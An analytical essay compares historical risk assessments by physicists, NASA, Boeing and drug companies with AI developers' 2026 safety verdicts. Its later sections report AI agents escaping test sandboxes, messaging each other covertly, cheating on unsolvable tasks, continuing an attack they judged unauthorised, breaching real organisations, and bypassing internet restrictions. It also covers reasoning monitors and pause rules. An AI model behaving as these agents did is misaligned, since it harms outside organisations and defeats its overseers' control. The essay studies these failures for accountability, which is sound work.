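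The physicists who reported on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere left open a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way, as Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. They also called for further work, because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, a year after the first test. Hans Bethe and others had worked on the problem earlier, but secrecy kept anyone outside the project from checking their work.

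Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, later gave the novelist Pearl Buck a more alarming account. According to her 1959 article, he said he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower. He also told her that accepting "the slavery of the Nazis" would be better than risking the end of mankind.

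Kent found nothing in LA-602 that could yield such a figure. In 2000 he asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that he did give the figure. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. If the story is true, Compton alone chose that limit for everybody, and nobody outside the project knew there was a choice to make. That would be a poor way to decide what risk was acceptable, even if the physicists' calculation was sound.

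Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the first atomic bombs, badly underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in March 1954 (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, *Probing the Improbable*, 2008). The designers predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the yield was 15 because they had neglected lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

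The Bravo designers wanted their best estimate, while Konopinski and his colleagues wanted an upper limit and assumed the more dangerous case wherever they were in doubt. That makes LA-602 more trustworthy than the Bravo calculation, but it could still contain the same kind of mistake, because overstating known effects does not account for an overlooked one.

### Particle colliders and the chance that a safety argument is wrong

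In 1999 physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory were about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself. In the worst case, a strangelet would slowly turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres across.

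Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to investigate. One, Robert Jaffe, called the safety question absurd. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) reports that he said the director feared ignoring it would damage the laboratory's reputation. The four worked at universities rather than at Brookhaven, so their jobs didn't depend on what they concluded. But the laboratory had chosen them, and physicists in their field wanted the experiment's results.

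In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that there was no reason to delay starting the collider. A dangerous strangelet would have to meet four conditions, each unlikely according to theory. For instance, it would need a negative electric charge, because a positive one would repel ordinary nuclei. The physicists also cited as evidence the Moon's survival through billions of years of similar collisions with cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space.

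In the first version of their risk assessment, under fairly cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the risk from RHIC was below about 1 in 10,000. They called this "a comfortable margin of error". The figure is an upper bound, and the true risk may well be zero. But a bound that high is little reassurance on its own, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing six billion people amounts to 600,000 expected deaths. When Kent objected, they withdrew the phrase, lowered the bound to 1 in 100,000 and said that they weren't trying to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understands it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

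Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, drew the wrong conclusion from their own risk estimate. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) estimated that running the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) for ten years had at most a 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth. They inferred that it would be safe to run it for 500 million years. But that is 50 million times as long, and 50 million times their ceiling is 1, so their figure was compatible with RHIC almost certainly destroying the Earth at some point in that time.

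Kent multiplied their ten-year ceiling on the probability of catastrophe by the world's population and got 120 expected deaths. De Rújula called this sort of calculation "absurd". Kent replied that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He accepts that most experts find the theoretical case against strangelets convincing, and objects to how physicists handled risk rather than to their physics. Before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, he wants people to agree on acceptable limits on risk, with help from experts who have no stake in the experiment.

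CERN had more at stake with its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a bigger American collider after spending $2 billion on it, and many physicists lost their jobs. Johnson (2009) argues in *The Black Hole Case* that this experience taught particle physicists to stick together and anticipate political threats.

He also traces how their argument for safety kept changing. In 1999 the RHIC panel called an accelerator powerful enough to make a dangerous black hole "a pipe dream". Two years later, the physicist Steven Giddings calculated that the LHC might make one black hole every second if space had hidden extra dimensions. A CERN panel then argued that these black holes would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974, although nobody had observed this. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped persuade physicists of Hawking's prediction, called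 the prediction an open question in a paper he co-wrote.

Giddings and CERN's Michelangelo Mangano looked for a safety argument that would hold even if black holes didn't evaporate. They found that a stable black hole might consume the Earth in as little as 300,000 years if there were five dimensions, so they couldn't rely on slow growth. They based their argument on eight white dwarfs, which are extremely dense stars. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would have made them too, and these stars would have trapped them and been destroyed long ago.

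Unruh thought that critics of the LHC had misused his paper. Scientists ought to replace weak arguments with better ones, but Johnson complains that when physicists replaced their 1999 argument in 2003, and replaced that one in 2008, they presented each new argument as confidently as the one they had just dropped. An outsider could not have told from their confidence which arguments would last.

CERN's management commissioned the final review from five physicists, at least four of them from its own theory division. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) concluded that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". They wrote that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. Giddings and Mangano had been more careful, arguing that the Earth's survival wasn't enough to show that the collider was safe, because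 a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could stay behind. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged this difference, but their comparison with 100,000 LHC programmes is easier to remember.

A physicist who calculates a tiny risk is really giving the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues use a standard formula to include the possibility that it isn't:

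P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the safety argument is sound, and P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Say a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. Give the argument a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is:

- Sound argument: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion
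- Flawed argument: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the claimed risk. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong, so making the calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

One in a thousand is a fair estimate of how often scientists make serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones do. The CERN paper on RHIC reaches its conclusion in about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong.

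In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the RHIC argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. They repaired the argument and got a risk below one in a trillion per year, but RHIC had already been running for five years. Critics also made mistakes. Kent's published paper gave one of the ceilings as 1 in 5,000, and Johnson repeated the number in 2009. Johnson later tried to derive it and couldn't, and in 2015 Kent corrected it to 1 in 10,000.

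The weakest part of the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. Jaffe and colleagues observe that finding a flaw in the cosmic-ray evidence doesn't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. If the risk given a flawed argument is one in a trillion instead of one in a thousand, the total risk goes back to about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows much about this number. They calculate that it would have to be below 0.15% for the LHC if people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously wrong. They thought nobody had yet justified a figure that low.

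The formula shows that physics alone can't justify a very small probability, though it doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no group of people is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

Several independent arguments make a safety case stronger, because the case fails only if all of them are wrong. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for offering more than one. Even if black holes didn't evaporate, those made by cosmic rays would probably carry an electric charge that stopped them inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. If that argument failed too, the survival of white dwarfs would still be evidence of safety. These arguments share some physics, though, so multiplying their chances of failure would make the case look stronger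 than it is.

In AI, the correction matters much more when a developer concludes that a model could not cause a catastrophe than when someone already estimates a large risk. A possible flaw would barely change an estimate of 10%, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

### The biologists who paused

Molecular biologists are the best example of researchers restraining themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to insert DNA from an animal tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

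In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, several of whom used the technique themselves, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold back from two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the suspected danger. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded.

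No known epidemic followed, and within a few years the institutes had relaxed the rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been unnecessary. If he was right, the biologists overestimated the danger, which caused some delay and expense, but underestimating it might have killed people.

The signatories also had less to lose than AI developers do. A researcher might miss a discovery during a pause of several months, but nobody had yet built an industry on the technique. Herbert Boyer, another signatory, co-founded Genentech, the first big company based on it, in 1976. A pause was also easier to organise because relatively few laboratories could do the work, and many depended on the same public funds.

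Critics objected that the researchers had set the agenda, which concentrated on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. Biologists were the right people to judge whether a weakened bacterium could live in the gut, but that didn't entitle them to decide which questions the public should care about.

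In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of local residents, who heard evidence for several months and then let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. The residents had no stake in the research and came close to agreeing with the researchers, though they had to learn most of the science from those same researchers.

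### What engineers knew and what their organisations decided

The Asilomar biologists could stop their own experiments, but in a large organisation the people who know a hazard best often don't decide whether to stop work. Their managers may also describe the hazard very differently.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, described in an appendix to its report how people at NASA disagreed about the risk. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

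NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been right for every flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% if the engineers' figure had been right.

The night before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised their managers and NASA against flying because cold weather might stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. NASA officials, who wanted to keep to their schedule, challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers did not want to lose NASA as a customer, and they withdrew it.

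The engineers had no large cold-weather trials to prove their case. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares them with people who warn about AI, whose probabilities are also criticised for resting on judgement rather than statistics. A decision to launch also rests on judgement, so demanding hard numbers only from those who object favours whoever wants to go ahead.

An organisation can also arrive at a very low estimate of risk without overruling anyone, by giving too little weight to ordinary mistakes. In 1997 NASA launched Cassini, a probe to Saturn that carried 33 kilograms of plutonium and would pass close to the Earth again on its way. By Johnson's reading of NASA's figures, about 5,000 people would have died of cancer if the probe had burned up in the atmosphere. Outside scientists' estimates ranged from 200,000 to 40 million deaths. NASA put the chance of such an accident below one in a million,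 and the chance that a software error would cause it at 3 in a trillion.

Cassini passed Earth safely in August 1999. Weeks later, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because some of the mission's software used imperial units instead of metric ones. One loss can't show how common such errors are, but it makes NASA's figure of 3 in a trillion very hard to believe. NASA had relied on that figure before anyone had a reason to question it.

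Boeing's employees, unlike NASA's, also did part of the regulator's job, because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let some of them approve parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus, and had promised one airline $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents who did this approval work reported possible undue pressure.

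The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the design was vulnerable if that sensor failed. It also reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.

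The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered its flight-control software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that there might be about 15 more over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

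People at Boeing and Thiokol had noticed the danger, and some had said so, at least to their colleagues, but their organisations still reached the wrong verdict. Whether "the builders" of a technology can be trusted therefore depends on which builders are meant. A company's published assessment may be less reliable than the private opinion of the engineers whose work went into it.

### Companies that test their own drugs

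Drug companies have sponsored thousands of trials of their own products, enough for statistical analysis, which two crashes or two colliders are not. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, written for Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled comparisons from 75 papers. These papers compared trials of drugs and medical devices according to who had paid for them.

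Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). For example, if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that the product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to have a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For results about harms, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show a difference in either direction.

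These ratios don't prove that money biased anyone. Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work. The sponsored studies also did no worse on the usual checks of method, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment (blinding). A company could produce a similar gap without breaking any rule inside a trial, by comparing its drug with a weak rival or leaving a disappointing result unpublished.

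Conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). This finding is harder to explain by companies' skill at picking good drugs, because a better drug should improve both the results and the conclusions. It fits the laboratory experiments, in which people had more room for bias when they interpreted facts than when they counted them. The estimate is based on only a handful of papers, though.

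### Feedback, reversibility and the power to stop

The cases differ in how soon people could discover a mistake, whether they could undo it, and who was able to stop the work.

| Hazard | When a mistake would show | Could people undo it? | Who could stop the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | At once, but too late | No | Leaders of a secret project | No ignition |
| RHIC and the LHC | Possibly years later | No | The laboratories and their funders | No known harm |
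| Recombinant DNA | Days to years | Only if the organism didn't spread | Researchers, then funders and local government | No known epidemic |
| Space shuttle | On early flights, as damage to seals | Not a lost crew, but NASA could ground the fleet | NASA's managers | Two losses in 135 flights |
| 737 MAX | In simulators, then within two years of certification | Not a crash, but regulators could ground the fleet | Boeing and regulators | Two crashes |
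| New drugs | Months to years | Often, by withdrawing the drug | Companies and regulators | More favourable results in sponsored trials |

Quick feedback helped NASA's managers less than one might expect, because they took evidence of a problem as reassurance. Hot gas had damaged shuttle seals on several flights before *Challenger*, in one case burning a third of the way through a seal. NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers hadn't intended the seals to burn at all, so any burning meant that something was wrong.

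The power to stop the work seems to have mattered more. Berg could cancel his own experiment and lost little by it. Boisjoly could only advise, and the managers who could delay the launch were answerable for the schedule. An AI safety researcher is usually in a position closer to Boisjoly's than to Berg's.

A developer can withdraw a faulty chatbot much as a company withdraws a drug, but a superintelligence out of human control would be more like a burning atmosphere, which no one could put out. Years of competent repairs to chatbots would be good evidence that a developer can fix reversible failures, but much weaker evidence that it can get something right the first time when a failure couldn't be undone.

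The bomb tests, the colliders and recombinant DNA all turned out well, but as with the release of GPT-5, each good outcome is very weak evidence that the people who judged the risk had judged it well. This is because even a reckless gamble with the atmosphere would probably have turned out well. The better reason to trust LA-602 is that other physicists can now check its argument for mistakes.

Repeated success is better evidence, but it takes a great many successes to show that a risk is very small. The shuttle flew 24 times before *Challenger* without losing a crew. Someone who had initially thought the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 equally likely should by then have been only 56% confident in the managers' estimate. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

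Near misses can reveal a problem much sooner than disasters do, if people treat them as warnings. NASA's managers took 24 safe landings as evidence of safety, even though seals had burnt on some of those flights.

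## AI developers' own safety verdicts compared with what was found later

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Outsiders can now compare these near misses with what the companies had believed about their own precautions. The public seldom sees how companies reach judgements during internal tests like these, but it sees more of the process when they launch a product.

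### How Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model explains why the company considered it safe enough to sell. Anthropic decided to treat the model as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, and kept the extra biological safeguards it had put on earlier models. It also concluded that the model was far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, was low.

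AI that speeds up AI research leaves people less time to find out what is wrong with each model. Anthropic therefore looks for a sustained doubling in its pace of development caused by AI. The company sets its own threshold for automated research and had recently revised it, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). Its staff found Opus 5.5 about as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5.1, or slightly better. They also measured the company's pace of work and saw no sustained doubling caused by AI. Outsiders examined part of this assessment.

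The terms "sustained" and "caused by AI" leave much more room for interpretation than a test score does. In a hypothetical case, a company's research moves 2.4 times as fast as it did a year ago, but the company has also hired people and bought chips. If managers estimate that the new staff and chips alone would have made the work 1.3 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of 1.85, which is under the threshold, but if they estimate 1.15, AI accounts for 2.09, which is over it. Nobody can rerun the year without the AI to check, and the people choosing the estimate know which result is more convenient.

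Anthropic adds that outside testing produced findings consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had access to the model for ten business days and tried it on five tasks, including a version of a popular contest in AI research. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR says it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold, and it didn't assess the model's alignment. It drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the result. Its work bears on whether there was a dramatic speedup, but it can't show whether the factor is 1.85 or 2.09.

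Sometimes outsiders can't properly check a developer's verdict. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK government's AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own programme of outside testing confirmed this. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), that left the public with only OpenAI's word.

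At Anthropic, other employees do much of the checking. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi writes that Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that a model from earlier in the year could do AI research by itself. The company went ahead based on a survey of its own employees. By July, models did too well on the autonomy tests for the results to reveal much. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complains that Anthropic was "going on vibes".

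In its risk report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls assessments of what a model can do "difficult and subjective". To avoid relying on them, it had promised a full report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. A survey of employees may be the best measure available, since nobody else knows how much of the employees' work the model can do, but they have a stake in the answer.

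Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5.5 and new biological weapons depends partly on its earlier verdict on Mythos 5.1. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had disqualified the older model. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, but modest differences add up over several. If each of five successive models is 8% more capable than the one before, the last is 47% more capable than the starting point, even though no approved step was larger than 8%. Running the full set of tests on every model, as Anthropic seems to have done here, limits this problem as long as the tests can still detect differences between models.

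Anthropic publishes unflattering results about its own models. When tested as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) without the extra safeguards that customers get, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations involving requests about surveillance and influence campaigns. A company that wanted to publish only reassuring results would have left these out, although customers could have discovered some of them.

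In another test, Opus 5.5 tried to bypass limits on its actions about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). That is a large improvement per task, but the total number of attempts would return to its earlier level if people gave the cheaper, faster model nearly seven times as many tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) acknowledges that the company's alignment testing "still has limits", even with the addition of longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The best-known real incident began with agents working on tasks they couldn't solve.

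### What OpenAI believed about its sandbox

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It said it had told the police but didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attack involved tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

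OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software, partly to decide what safeguards a public version would need, so it ran the models with weaker safeguards than its customers get. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and most of them should not have been able to reach the internet or one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox.

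The sandbox had flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. METR investigated the agents' behaviour separately and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The first message between agents dates from 12 May, and an agent first reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed instances of both in late May. On 4 July, heavy use by agents knocked out an internal service, and security staff repaired it. The leaders handling the failure didn't know that agents had been using the service to communicate, so OpenAI resumed its tests. Agents were on the internet again by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July because of odd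 activity on its network, which the agents were by then also attacking. Staff linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

About six weeks passed between the first sighting inside OpenAI and the attack, and another eight days passed before OpenAI's alarm. OpenAI was quick to tell the public, doing so one day after its staff understood what had happened, but it did badly at passing a warning from one team to another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. At Boeing and Thiokol, too, somebody had noticed the danger and the organisation went ahead. Unlike at those companies, nobody at OpenAI seems to have overruled an objection, because the people in charge hadn't heard one.

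OpenAI might have been less open if it had found the breach first. Hugging Face had already published an account and reported a crime, which gave OpenAI strong reasons to admit its role before an investigator discovered it. Without Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI might also have taken longer to realise that its agents had attacked anybody else.

OpenAI already had software that scans agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used the software in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. The company says the version running in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew about the attack. The claim is therefore weak evidence of what the software would have caught in July, and even weaker evidence of how it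 would handle a different kind of attack.

The test contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. Some agents refused to take part, and some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on.

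Outsiders had seen a milder sign of the trouble a few weeks earlier. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. OpenAI later named cheating as one of the main causes of the attack, although GPT-5.6 Sol played only a small part in it and cheating on a software test is much less serious than breaking into a company. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish.

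Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so there was no system card to compare with what happened. Even an accurate card for a public model might not have helped. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and controls. A model could therefore have done very well in a test of the product and still been dangerous inside the company.

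Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) had warned about this in April in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They point out that a company's internal models are usually more capable than its public ones, have access to more sensitive systems and get little outside scrutiny. Laws in California and New York require reports on the risks of internal use but let developers decide most of what goes in them. California also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. OpenAI went public well within 15 days of its staff understanding the attack, but a deadline doesn't help while a company is unaware that it has had an incident.

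OpenAI later added to its public account of the incident that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, doesn't fault anyone for such changes, because the real failure would be to alter the claims silently. A heading in the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August is harder to defend, because it still describes such tests as run "in a secure environment". Presumably the company means that it designed the environment to be secure, but the attack disproved that judgement.

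### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic admitted that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests that went back to April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. These details come from Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Such tests normally have practice targets, and whoever set these up evidently didn't realise that the models could reach real ones.

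Anthropic made the disclosure three to four months after the earliest test. It apparently did so voluntarily, which counts in its favour. The timing suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment led Anthropic to search its own records or to speak sooner, though it doesn't prove either. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

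Anthropic's published view of misalignment also changed that summer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeated the company's earlier judgement that Claude Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk and reported no new concerns about Opus 5. By 1 September, when it published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk to "low", though the labels alone don't show how large the increase was.

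The breaches show that Anthropic had less control over its tests than it believed, and its verdicts on alignment depend on those tests. The breaches don't show that the July verdict was wrong, because a model that attacks a real company after somebody gave it the wrong target may only be following instructions, which is a different problem from misalignment.

In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. NASA's managers reasoned in much the same way from 24 safe flights. Anthropic also has several other arguments, including some based on its attempts to train misaligned models on purpose and learn from the results. The report lists ways the company could be mistaken, such as that its models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment,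 which is not an independent opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

Opus 5.5 then got the best score so far on Anthropic's main alignment test, and the company left its risk rating at "low". That was sensible because the test consists of simulated scenarios, and the summer's trouble came from real systems that people had mistaken for safe ones.

### Ratings, pauses and a shelved model

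Developers have also reached verdicts that cost them money. In April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic decided against a general release because it expected one to speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. By July Anthropic was selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with additional safeguards.

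On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The rating led OpenAI to restrict the model's release rather than halt it. Two days after the confirmation, the company began releasing the model to selected organisations, and it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The rating was also partly in OpenAI's interest, since calling a model dangerously capable also tells customers that it is very capable.

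OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and moved staff to security and alignment. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and resumed it two days after publishing its account of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

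OpenAI paused work again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions on September 20, despite the new controls, and OpenAI ended that run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. The public learned this from the Wall Street Journal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

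| When in 2026 | What the developer did | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release | At least six weeks of use inside the company |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic reported pausing some training and tests | It had disclosed three breaches |
| 1 September | OpenAI rated Astra Critical | The same attack, and its own tests of the model |
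| By 25 September | OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models | Another agent had got past its restrictions |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had done badly in internal tests |

Most of these decisions followed an incident that outsiders already knew about or soon would, which makes them weaker evidence of good judgement than decisions made without public pressure. Suppose a company is equally likely to judge danger well or merely to react to publicity. A company with good judgement would shelve a failing model 80% of the time, whether or not outsiders were watching. A reactive company would do so 60% of the time with journalists and politicians watching, but might do so only 10% of the time in a quiet year. Seeing the company shelve a model should therefore raise your confidence in its judgement from 50% to 57% if it was under scrutiny,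 and to 89% if it was a quiet year.

By this reasoning, the handling of Mythos Preview is better evidence of sound judgement than the pauses in August. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra falls in between. The company acted on its own tests before the model reached the public, but those tests found a kind of misbehaviour it had learned to worry about two months earlier.

OpenAI discovered gaps in its safety procedures only after an attack on somebody else. It now expects staff to stop the relevant work after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also writing clearer rules about who may halt a run and who may restart one. These changes are sensible, and judgement that improves after an incident is still worth having.

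### Rules that their authors can change

A developer's safety verdict also depends on its own rules, which it can rewrite. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic thoroughly revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, including its original pledge to pause development. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, the new policy relies largely on published risk reports and plans for future safety work.

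Anthropic's main reason is the race argument, and its trouble with subjective thresholds is a second. If nobody can say with confidence whether a model has crossed a threshold, a rule that takes effect only at that threshold will either fail to apply or apply by accident. Outsiders can criticise a detailed argument about the risk if the company publishes one whether or not the model has crossed it. An honest statement that the company would carry on is also more useful than a promise it would break.

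If five companies all adopted the exception, at least four would not have to pause, because at most one can have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race none of them would have to pause, and that is when developers have the most reason to cut corners.

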